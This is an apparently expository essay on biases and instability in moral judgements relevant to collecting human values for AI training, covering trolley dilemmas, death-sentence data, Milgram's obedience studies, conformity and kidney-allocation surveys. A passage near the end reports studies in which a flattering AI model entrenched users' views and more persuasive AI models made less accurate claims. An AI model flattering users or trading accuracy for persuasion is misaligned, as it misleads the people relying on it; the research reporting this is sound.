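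The last experiment tried to create a political leaning instead of measuring one. Ninety-two students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words, such as "flag" and "loyal", or multicultural ones, such as "diversity". Students who saw the patriotic words were more accepting of the attack that killed Iraqis (*d* = 0.71), but the words made no reliable difference to judgements of the attack that killed Americans. This is the weakest of the results, because the main test only just reached statistical significance and psychologists have since failed to replicate several well-known effects of this kind of priming.

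Liberals who had read about Tyrone leaned towards the rule against killing innocents, while those who had read about Chip leaned towards saving the greater number. None of the participants had to say that one person's life was worth more than another's. The researchers interpret this as people reaching the verdict they wanted and then endorsing whichever general principle supported it. Pizarro says in *People apply principles inconsistently, study finds* (Medical Xpress, 2010) that people treat a principle as "universal and absolute when I want it to be".

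The evidence for this interpretation is less direct than it seems, because the score combined verdicts on the case with agreement with the principles. The paper doesn't report the two separately, so the verdicts may have changed much more than agreement with the principles did. But if the interpretation is right, asking raters to explain their choices will not expose this kind of bias, because a rater can give a respectable reason for either verdict.

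These experiments badly need direct replication because their samples were small, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest is probably *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* (Voelkel and Brandt, 2018), which reports two preregistered experiments with 958 participants in total. It found that the difference between liberals' and conservatives' moral values depended on which group the questions were about. That supports the general idea that partisans apply values selectively, but it doesn't confirm the results for Chip and Tyrone.

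### Who seems acceptable to sacrifice

In 2010 Mina Cikara and three colleagues used dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and varied the social groups of the people involved, going beyond race and nationality. *Warmth and competence as distinct dimensions of value in social emotions* (Cikara, 2017) describes the theory behind the groupings. In this theory, people see a group as warm if it seems to cooperate with them and as competent if it has high status, and each combination of warmth and competence evokes a typical emotion.

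| | Seen as competent | Seen as less competent |
|---|---|---|
| Seen as warm | The middle class (admiration) | Elderly and disabled people (pity) |
| Seen as cold | Rich people (envy) | Drug addicts (disgust) |

Participants found it most acceptable to sacrifice, and least acceptable to save, people they saw as neither warm nor competent, such as the homeless. They found it most acceptable to save members of their own group who seemed both warm and competent, such as Americans. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* cautions that such rankings could vary markedly between samples.

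A survey designer who checked only whether respondents favoured their own group could miss a bias that all the groups share. For example, rich and poor respondents, or black and white ones, may all hold the same low opinion of homeless people. Recruiting a more diverse sample would not cancel out this kind of bias.

Loyalty to a nation has a more limited effect. In *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2014) gave people dilemmas in which they could save five fellow citizens only by dying themselves. Over 90 per cent said that self-sacrifice was the moral course, but only people who were "strongly fused" with their country, meaning that they felt a visceral sense of oneness with it, tended to choose it. Asking people what is right would therefore have produced very different results from asking them what they would do.

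An earlier experiment by the same team tested how far this loyalty extends. Sixty-six Spaniards imagined two runaway trolleys, one about to kill five Europeans and the other five Americans. They could save either group by jumping in front of its trolley. Most of the 25 who were fused with Spain chose to die for the Europeans, while most of the other 41 chose to do nothing. Participants' feelings towards Americans did not predict their choices, which suggests that attachment to Europeans mattered more than hostility to Americans.

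### The victim's race in death sentences

Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) warn that psychologists rely too much on sensational sacrifice dilemmas, because patterns found with these dilemmas may not hold in a wider range of situations. Court records show how people decide when a life really is at stake.

The best-known study covers more than 2,000 cases in Georgia from the 1970s. David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth could not change the victims' race, so they used statistics to compare otherwise similar cases. They adjusted for factors including the nature of the crime, its location and the characteristics of offender and victim, according to Oregon State University's *Policy Making*. Phillips and Marceau's *Whom the State Kills* reports that the odds of a death sentence were about four times as high if at least one victim was white as if none was. Quadrupling the odds would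 raise a 5 per cent chance of a death sentence to about 17 per cent. The defendant's race was not a significant predictor.

Later research has found similar patterns. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Race of Victim Effect and the Death Penalty* describes a 2024 study that extended the Georgia research and found that victims' race and sex influenced cases at every stage from the first charge to execution. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Study Finds Racial Bias in Louisiana's Death Penalty* describes a Louisiana study that found white suspects were twice as likely to be sentenced to death if the victim was white. Black suspects were 8.6 times more likely to be sentenced to death if the victim was white than if the victim was black.

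In these studies, unlike in the experiments, the victim's race isn't randomly assigned, so killings of white people may differ from other killings in ways the records don't capture, such as how convincing the witnesses were. Statistical adjustment can also hide bias. If police document aggravating details more thoroughly when the victim is white, adjusting for those details as if they were neutral facts removes part of the effect researchers want to measure.

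The figures also do not isolate anyone's moral judgement. A death sentence follows decisions by police, prosecutors and jurors, and a prosecutor who values all victims equally might still seek the death penalty mainly where a jury seems likely to agree. In 1987 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four in *McCleskey v. Kemp* that the Georgia evidence did not prove discrimination in the defendant's own case. Preference data has the same limitation, since we cannot tell from a consistent racial slant across thousands of labels which of them would have been different if the person being judged had been of another race.

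The courts were harsher when the victim was white, whereas Californian liberals objected more to the death of a man with a black-sounding name. A developer therefore can't measure racial bias in one population and subtract it from another's answers.

### How an average hides a shift

In the lifeboat experiment, the victim's name had no reliable effect on the average answer of all 176 participants. The researchers found the liberals' shift only when they took participants' politics into account. If liberals and conservatives were equally biased in opposite directions, their biases could cancel out completely in the average.

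| Share who approve of the sacrifice | Chip | Tyrone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 60 per cent | 40 per cent | 20 points |
| Conservatives | 40 per cent | 60 per cent | −20 points |
| Half liberals, half conservatives | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 0 |
| 70 per cent liberals | 54 per cent | 46 per cent | 8 points |

An evenly mixed sample seems perfectly impartial, even though the name changes the verdicts of at least a fifth of its members. If the company later recruits more liberals, the data will show a bias although nobody has changed their mind. Uhlmann and colleagues never found a reliable opposite shift among conservatives in the experiments with names, so the shifts in their data only partly cancelled out. Swann and colleagues found clearer opposite shifts. Hurrying people made those strongly fused with their country more willing to sacrifice themselves, and made everyone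 else less willing to do so.

The remedy is to compare the two versions within each subgroup, but detecting a difference between two subgroups' shifts takes about four times as many participants as detecting a shift of the same size in the whole sample. For a *d* of 0.5, that means about 512 people instead of 128.

Giving everyone both versions can hide a bias too. Uhlmann and colleagues had 38 students judge the Chip and Tyrone trolley cases one after the other, in either order, without going back to change the first answer. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.98, and all 38 students wrote that race should not be a factor. Liberals who read about Tyrone first had average scores of −0.45 for him and −0.51 for Chip, in standardised units. Those who read about Chip first averaged 0.19 for both. If the two orders count equally, liberals' averages are −0.13 for Tyrone and −0.16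 for Chip, which looks like no bias at all. Yet the first name still seems to have influenced both answers. These students made their second answer match their first, which is not the same as correcting the first. (The sample was tiny, and the analysis seems to have counted each student's two nearly identical answers as independent, which would exaggerate the evidence for a political difference.)

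Consistent answers also don't prove that someone considers the changed feature irrelevant. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2016) found that people become more consistent when they consider the lever and footbridge versions of the trolley problem together. Many philosophers would defend treating those cases differently, so some participants may have given up a distinction they could have justified. It is safer to measure the shift with separate groups and then ask people directly whether the feature should count.

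### Which kinds of partiality to keep

Race is the easiest case because the students rejected it as a factor when asked. Removing a racial shift, in either direction, therefore brings the data closer to what most of them say they believe. One could argue that a black victim's life should count for more because of past injustice, and Uhlmann and colleagues considered whether liberals believed this, but the students' answers don't fit that explanation.

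Favouring people close to oneself is different, because 54 per cent of the students thought that closeness should count. In the footbridge case in *Latent Fairness in Adults' Relationship-Based Moral Judgments*, people were most reluctant to harm a relative and most willing to harm a criminal. Defenders of partiality argue that relationships create duties. Hester and Gray describe a theory on which selling something for the highest possible profit is fine if the buyer is a stranger but wrong if the buyer is your mother. Impartialists reply that a stranger's life matters just as much, and that favouring relatives is justified only where it makes things better overall, as when parents look after children whose needs they know best. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* points out that most people want to give to charities that move them, even if they know that other charities would do more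 good per dollar, and regard this as acceptable or even praiseworthy. Anyone measuring public values has to include this preference, even if a utilitarian would call it a mistake.

Pooling answers from many people can still distort this value. If a thousand respondents each favour their own mother, the average gives no extra weight to any one mother, even though the respondents share the principle that people may favour their own mothers. That principle is relevant when someone asks an AI system how to divide their savings between a parent and a charity, but it doesn't help decide which stranger should receive a kidney. Data collectors therefore need to record how the person deciding is related to the people affected, as well as who those people are.

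Nationality is harder because opinion seems to depend on the question. Most students said that it should not affect whether harming someone is acceptable, but many people think that a government should spend more on its own citizens, who pay its taxes and live under its laws. The conservatives in the war experiment accepted American attacks more readily than Iraqi ones, so they did not allow foreigners the same partiality towards their own country. They could still have defended this preference by arguing that the American cause was just.

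A national health service might reasonably give weight to its citizens' preference for compatriots. An AI company with users in many countries has less reason to, because pooling such preferences would favour whichever country supplied the most raters. It could instead keep the judgements separate by country and disclose how it combines them.

Developers could also survey raters about which factors should count before deciding which shifts to remove. With opinion on health split 51 to 49, removing its influence would impose one side's view on the other. Removing the influence of race also overrides the 13 per cent who said it should count. Developers have good reason to override them, but that reason is their own moral judgement that people of all races count equally, which they would hold whatever the survey found.

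## Experiments with authorities and advisers

People also change their verdicts after learning what an expert, an official, a majority or a chatbot thinks. The most famous experiments on authority measured conduct instead, testing how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger on a scientist's orders.

### Milgram's procedure

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran these experiments in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University. In the first published version, *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), he recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what he called a study of memory.

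1. The participant drew lots with another man, who was an actor. The draw was rigged, so the participant always became the "teacher" and the actor the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room.
2. The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words. For each wrong answer he had to press the next of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks, but the teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts.
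3. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer.
4. If the teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". The session ended if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

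Twenty-six of the 40 men in Milgram's experiment pressed the last switch. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and the other 14 had all refused by 375. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and on average they expected 1.2 per cent of people to reach the end. A sample of 40 gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent, which is still far above the students' prediction.

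### What changed the rate

Milgram ran 23 versions in all. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 43.6 per cent obeyed, but the rate varied greatly between versions.

| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner cries out from the next room (baseline) | 25 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
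| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

When two fellow teachers, both actors, refused to continue, the rate of full obedience fell from 62.5 to 10 per cent. That converts to a *d* of about 1.5, three times the average effect of positive versus negative wording. It is less certain how many people continued when the experimenters disagreed. Smeulers (2020) writes in *Milgram Revisited* that everyone stopped, but Haslam and colleagues count four people who continued in the second part of a two-part session.

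In the last row, nobody gave orders about the voltage, and only one man in 40 chose the maximum. This is probably the best evidence of what participants would have done by their own standards, so it is hard to argue that most of them wanted to hurt the learner.

Prestige seems to have mattered less than textbooks suggest. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in the industrial town of Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people gave the maximum shock, compared with 26 of 40 in the equivalent version at Yale. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting after they accounted for other differences between versions. When an apparent fellow volunteer took over from the experimenter and decided the shocks, 11 of 20 still gave the maximum. But Milgram ran the versions one after another over about ten months, with only 20 or 40 people in each, so small differences between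 their results are weak evidence.

### Replications that stop at 150 volts

No ethics committee would approve the full procedure today. Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and he had to halt one session when a salesman's nervous laughter became a violent seizure. Smeulers reports the historian Gina Perry's finding that about three-quarters of the 780 participants did not learn at the time that the shocks were fake. Some waited almost a year to find out, and one checked the death notices in the newspapers for two weeks.

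Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated one version of Milgram's experiment up to 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. Of Milgram's participants who continued beyond that point, 79 per cent went on to 450 volts, so Burger used people's willingness to continue as a guide to what they would have done. In his basic version 70 per cent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent of Milgram's participants. If the 79 per cent still holds, about 55 per cent would have reached 450 volts.

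Burger also had some participants watch another teacher refuse. To his surprise, this had little effect on obedience, although seeing others refuse had nearly eliminated it in Milgram's study. Milgram used two dissenters and a much longer session, and either could explain the different results.

*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) used Burger's procedure with 80 people in Poland. Ninety per cent pressed the tenth switch, according to Smith (2017) in *New Milgram replication in Poland*. Two of the same researchers repeated the result in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), where 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches. In a second group, where participants first spent eight minutes helping the learner memorise the material, 31 of 40 did. The difference could easily be due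 to chance, though the experimenter had to prod the second group more often.

These Polish rates do not show that Poles are more obedient than Americans. In the 2025 study, Grzyb and Dolinski removed the learner's final demand to be released, so participants never faced the protest that Burger's estimate depends on. They also told everyone at least three times that they could leave and keep the money. It is striking that so many people continued anyway, but this is weak evidence about what they would have done at 300 volts.

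### Obedience, shared purpose or disbelief

Researchers still disagree about why people continued. Milgram thought that they entered an "agentic state", carrying out the experimenter's wishes without feeling fully responsible for their actions. If so, they should have blamed the experimenter and obeyed direct orders. But Grzyb and Dolinski note that fully obedient participants assigned the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than themselves, and that the fourth prod, the only unmistakable order, always led to refusal. They still defend Milgram's account, arguing that participants may have judged themselves more harshly afterwards and that the fourth prod, which told them they had "no other choice", contradicted an earlier assurance that they could withdraw.

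The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher instead propose "engaged followership", the idea that people continue because they identify with the scientific project and want to help it succeed (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022, *Engaged followership and toxic science*). This explains why "The experiment requires that you continue" worked better than an order. It also predicts that people who went to the end cared about the science, but two sets of recordings suggest that many did not.

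The first set consists of interviews the experimenter held immediately after the sessions. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz's analysis of 91 of them. Fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six of the 91 people interviewed used the word "science" or "scientific". Just under 60 per cent of the obedient participants said they had been following instructions. Haslam and Reicher rely on later questionnaires, in which participants said they were glad to have served science, but by then Milgram had told them what the study was really about.

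David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recordings of Milgram's sessions for whether participants, acting as teachers, followed the memory test's rules, such as announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, reports that obedient participants broke a rule in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6 per cent for those who later quit. Many obedient participants read out the next question while the learner was screaming, which made the test pointless. Participants devoted to the research would be unlikely to do this unless they were panicking.

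A third explanation is that people saw through the deception. If so, those who believed in the shocks should have stopped sooner. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, using an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who did not. If belief made no difference, this would happen in 18 or more versions about once in 190 tries.

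Belief therefore seems to have mattered, but it is doubtful that most participants thought the shocks were fake. In the 1963 study, they rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reanalysed Milgram's data and found that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. In their *Scientific American* article, *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they also ask why people would be so distressed by shocks they knew to be fake. Disbelief also explains the variations poorly, since a man who thought the learner was acting had no reason to stop when the experimenter left the room. Since researchers asked about belief only afterwards, some people who had gone to 450 volts may have persuaded themselves that they had never been fooled.

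In the interviews, 72 per cent of obedient participants said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. One of them explained, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me". He believed the experiment was real, but trusted the experimenter to know what was dangerous. He was mistaken about a fact, and the experimenter had encouraged the mistake by assuring him that the shocks caused no permanent damage.

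Researchers who studied the tapes disagree about how much pressure participants were under. Perry heard the experimenter invent new and more coercive prods, which she thought sounded like bullying. Kaposi studied 140 sessions and found almost no aggressive coercion (Medical Xpress, 2021). Kaposi also found that participants tended to leave when the experimenter tried to argue. A newer method removes doubt about whether the pain was genuine. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) dropped the cover story and had participants give real shocks to another person.

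### Obeying without agreeing

Whichever explanation is right, Milgram's studies are poor evidence that authority changes moral beliefs. He writes that participants often expressed deep disapproval of shocking a man who objected, and that some called it stupid and senseless. One businessman muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" but went on to the end. Dolan (2016) reports in *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram’s famous obedience experiment* that obedient participants resisted too. If a pollster had asked these men whether the experimenter's demands were right, many would probably have said no.

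Milgram's participants may have found it hard to stop partly because they would have had to confront the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that grouped versions of the experiment by whether participants could stop without such a confrontation. An average of about 11 per cent went to the end in versions where they could, compared with about 55 per cent in the others. This suggests that many people would rather do something they consider wrong than be rude to someone's face.

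The distinction between obedience and deference matters for value elicitation because a person recording a choice may be obeying, as when a rater follows a company's guidelines while privately disagreeing. An experiment on deference in moral judgement must ask people for their own verdict and change only what they know about someone else's.

### Learning what others think

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people would misjudge the length of a line if everyone else in the room did. Kundu and Cummins (2013), in *Morality and Conformity*, applied his method to moral dilemmas. Each participant sat with actors who gave unusual verdicts. Participants tended to call an act more permissible when the actors approved of it and less permissible when they did not.

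Since participants answered aloud, some may have conformed only to avoid standing out. In *Moral Conformity in Online Interactions*, Kelly, Ngo and colleagues (2017) told people online, without an audience, how others had supposedly judged a case. People's verdicts still moved towards the majority's, and rational arguments from the others influenced them more than emotional ones. Part of the shift therefore came from reasons, which makes it harder to call a bias.

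How much people conform to a majority depends on the position it takes and on how strongly they hold their own view. In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets (2017) found that participants conformed to a majority that opposed sacrificing one person for several, but not to a majority that supported it. In *Opposing Torture*, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) measured people's views on torture and then put them in a simulated discussion with a majority that supported it. Those who saw their opposition as a strong moral conviction conformed less.

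Tankard and Paluck (2017) tested the influence of official authority by tracking Americans' opinions before and after the Supreme Court established a right to same-sex marriage in June 2015. After the ruling, people thought that more of their fellow citizens supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. The ruling seems to have informed them about public opinion without persuading them, perhaps because the issue had been heavily debated and most people had already made up their minds.

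Political parties can have more influence on less familiar questions. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a strict welfare programme. When he also told them which party backed it, liberals and conservatives followed their own party almost regardless of what the programme contained. They denied that the party's position had influenced them, though they thought it would influence their opponents. The political scientist John Bullock (2011) found that when people had enough information about a policy, they relied on its content at least as much as on party endorsements. People may therefore defer to their party most when a survey gives them little information beyond the party's position.

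### Moral advice from AI

In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers were for the sacrifice and others were against it. The researchers then gave one of these answers to each of 767 Americans, who judged either the lever or the footbridge version of the trolley problem. Half the participants learned that a chatbot had written the advice, while the others thought it came from a human moral adviser.

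The advice shifted verdicts in both cases, and in the footbridge case it reversed the majority verdict. Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot made little difference. Yet 80 per cent of participants said they would have given the same verdict without the advice. Asking respondents whether a source influenced them therefore cannot replace a comparison group.

That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, but the same team's next experiment studied how users respond to advice. *ChatGPT's Advice Drives Moral Judgments with or without Justification* (2025) compared advice that gave reasons with a bare recommendation. People followed both equally readily, again whether they attributed the advice to a chatbot or to a human. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. This is closer to deference than Kelly and colleagues' result, because participants adopted a verdict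 without needing an argument for it.

Findings on how much people say they trust AI advisers are mixed. Myers and Everett (2025) found that people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones, particularly when the advice was to sacrifice one person for the greater good. But Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated advice on real dilemmas from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. Neither study measured whether the advice changed anyone's verdict, and Krügel and colleagues' results suggest that stated distrust is a poor predictor of whether it does.

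An adviser can also distort a person's moral judgement by agreeing with it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people discuss a real quarrel of their own with an AI model. Those who got a flattering model became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They seem to have counted the model's agreement as independent support for an opinion they already held. They also rated its answers more highly. Human raters' preference for an authoritative tone in AI answers may create a similar problem in training data.

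### Does the shift follow the adviser's reliability?

Deference is often reasonable. Whether compulsory vaccination is right depends partly on whether the vaccine is safe, which few people can work out for themselves. Someone who has spent years on a hospital ethics committee may also notice considerations that a newcomer would miss.

A simple calculation shows how much a reasonable person should move. Suppose an adviser gives the right answer to yes-or-no questions with probability *r*, whichever answer is right. After the adviser says that an act is permissible, the listener's odds that it is should change as follows:

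new odds = old odds × *r*/(1 − *r*)

Suppose someone thinks it 30 per cent likely that an act is permissible, and an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time says that it is. The advice multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 63 per cent, so it is rational for the person to change their mind. Advice from someone who is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged and should not affect anyone's judgement.

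Researchers can therefore test whether deference is an error by varying what people know about the adviser's reliability and checking whether the shift in their judgements changes with it. Krügel and colleagues had already done something close to this in *Zombies in the Loop?* (2022), with an algorithm that advised people on an ethical dilemma. Participants followed its advice both when they knew nothing about its training data and when they learned something about the data that should have made them distrust it. By this standard, their deference was an error. It is less clear whether participants in the ChatGPT experiment made the same error. A source that gives opposite answers to the same question deserves little weight, but each participant saw only one answer and had no way of knowing about the others.

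Research on political persuasion has found a similar pattern. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate, so people, who were not checking each claim, tended to change their opinions more when the model was less trustworthy.

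Majorities need a slightly different test, because their reliability depends on whether their members judge independently. If 11 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and judge separately, their majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent of the time if ten of them copy the first. A reasonable person should therefore change their view less if they learn that a majority copied its view from one source than if its members judged separately.

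Ethics has no agreed list of correct answers against which to score an adviser. Researchers can use partial substitutes, such as checking whether the adviser gets the relevant facts right, gives the same answer when the question is reworded, and has nothing to gain from the verdict. Some philosophers think even a reliable adviser would not be enough. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that morality requires people to understand why an act is wrong, which they can't do just by taking someone's word for it.

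Even reasonable deference is a problem for anyone collecting judgements. If a thousand raters consult the same chatbot and sensibly adopt its view, their answers amount to something close to one opinion, and averaging them gives a false impression of agreement. Asking raters for a verdict both before and after any advice preserves their independent answers and shows how much the advice changed them.

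## Surveys that ask the same person the same question again

A person's verdict can also change when nobody has offered advice and the question is the same. Experiments that compare separate groups can't detect this. Suppose 50% of respondents approve of a policy in March and 50% approve in April. The same people may have approved both times, or everyone may have tossed a coin in both months. The averages would be identical, but only in the first case could a researcher learn what any individual values. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by asking the same people the same question more than once.

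Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that researchers who elicit moral preferences for AI systems almost always ask each participant each question only once, and so assume that the participant would give the same answer on another day. Boerstler and colleagues tested this assumption with decisions about who should receive a donated kidney.

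### Ten sessions on who should get a kidney

In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient should receive the only available kidney. They could complete up to ten sessions, on five days a week for two weeks. The first study described patients by the decades of life they would gain, their dependent children, past drinking and serious crimes. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours of work after the transplant and obesity.

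Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They designed three of the six as easy controls. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the second would gain five years and had none.

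More than 99 per cent of answers to the easy pairs favoured the same patient, and participants stuck to their own usual choice about 99 per cent of the time. Participants disagreed with each other about four other pairs, and 10 to 14 per cent of answers to those differed from the participant's usual choice. These figures come from the paper's detailed results, but its abstract gives 10 to 18 per cent.

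Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because someone clicking at random would have changed their answers on the easy control pairs too. Misclicks don't explain much either. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2 per cent of the repeated trials.

The samples were small. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. People willing to make that many kidney decisions may be more careful than most, so the true rate of changed answers could be higher. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs. On each hard pair, between 15 and 23 people always made the same choice, while three or four split their choices about evenly.

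Participants wavered most when a decision was close by their own standards. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each fact, and scored each patient by adding up the weights. On the hard pairs, the smaller the gap between two patients' scores, the less stable the answers (a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability). Participants also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For example, one hard pair set a patient who would gain 10 years, had a dependent and had waited longer against one who would gain 20 years. Participants took an average of 9.1 seconds to give their usual answer and 13.7 seconds to depart from it. Discarding the fastest answers also did not make the rest more stable, so haste was probably not the main cause.

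The answers that change from day to day are those to the close calls, which is a problem for anyone who wants to model a person's values because those answers reveal the most. Easy pairs reveal little about how a particular person trades years of life against dependents, since nearly everyone would give a kidney to a patient who gains 20 years over one who gains five.

Kidney decisions don't seem unusual in this respect. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants switched sides when asked again. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared such dilemmas with two questionnaires about general moral views and found similar stability in all three.

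### A change of mind or a whim

Some of these reversals may be improvements, because the person may have thought more about the question between sessions. A researcher who treats such a change as noise would discard the better answer. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to distinguish real changes of mind from noise with a larger version of the kidney study. They analysed 404 people who had given valid answers in three to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Depending on the pair, 6 to 20 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual choice.

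The researchers also fitted a decision rule to each person's answers in each session, with weights for eight facts about the patients, such as years of life gained or past crimes. They then checked how often the rules from two sessions would pick the same patient from 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance agreement. Someone whose answers to close calls vary but whose rule stays the same probably has a settled view. A rule that keeps changing suggests that the person's view has changed or was never settled.

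Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median on each measure, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted rule | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied more and more on the fact they weighted most |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Did the same, starting from a more complicated rule |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Kept weighing many facts in much the same way |
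| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Kept weighing many facts but changed the weights a lot |

The researchers split the sample at the median, so the table places exactly half of it, 202 people, in the groups with less steady rules. That number does not measure how many people's values changed.

Some of the apparent change also comes from the method, because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule precisely. Boerstler and colleagues measured this by simulating a decision-maker who always applied one fixed rule to the pairs their participants had seen. Models fitted to this decision-maker's separate sessions agreed on only 88 or 89 per cent of all possible pairs, compared with about 80 per cent for real participants. Boerstler and colleagues take the difference as evidence that people change how they decide, but a person with a fixed rule who occasionally departed from it at random would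 also score below 88 per cent.

Models of two different people agreed on about 74 per cent of pairs, so participants seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. That comparison is a little unfair, because the models used to compare strangers each drew on all of a person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves each drew on just one and were less precise.

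The people whose rules became simpler are the hardest to interpret. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have grown tired and started looking only at the fact that mattered most to them. Or they may have worked out, over hundreds of decisions, what they really cared about, which would fit Slovic's account that people construct their preferences as they answer. A developer should prefer the early answers if people grew tired, and the late ones if they worked out what they cared about. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

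Another check is whether a change lasts. Someone who has found a good reason to favour the patient with children should still favour that patient a week later, whereas a change made on a whim will often reverse. Rehren found that the shifts in his data could not easily be explained by people changing their minds for reasons. That counts against seeing unstable answers as the result of reflection, at least over short periods and for people who had no particular cause to reconsider.

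Whatever its source, instability made people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each participant's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained on everyone's choices together. In three of four tests, predictions for the least steady group also got worse the more choices participants had made since the ones used for training. Some gap was inevitable, because the researchers had sorted people partly by how much their answers varied, and no method can fully predict answers that vary at random.

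### Answers with no opinion behind them

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. His evidence came from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers changed about as much over two years as over four, but they should have changed more over four if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and that the rest answered as if at random. He later called their answers "non-attitudes".

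Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, objected in 1975 that the fault lay with the survey, because vague questions can produce the same pattern even when people have firm views. A person with a firm view about housing and a different one about electricity might answer either way when one question covers both.

Converse's comparison is useful for the kidney data too. Keswani and colleagues found that the rules from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). That suggests a small amount of gradual change and a lot of variation unrelated to time. But the participants did have opinions, since they almost never wavered on the easy pairs. They knew that more years of life and more dependents both counted in a patient's favour, but many seem to have had no fixed view of how much weight to give one against the other.

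*Moral preference reversals* (2024) supports this view with a different method. It found that moral judgements can fully reverse when people do a different task with the same options, and it argues that people construct at least some of these judgements on the spot. The task influences such answers in a consistent direction, so they are not random, but they are not reports of an existing opinion either.

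### The most that any model could predict

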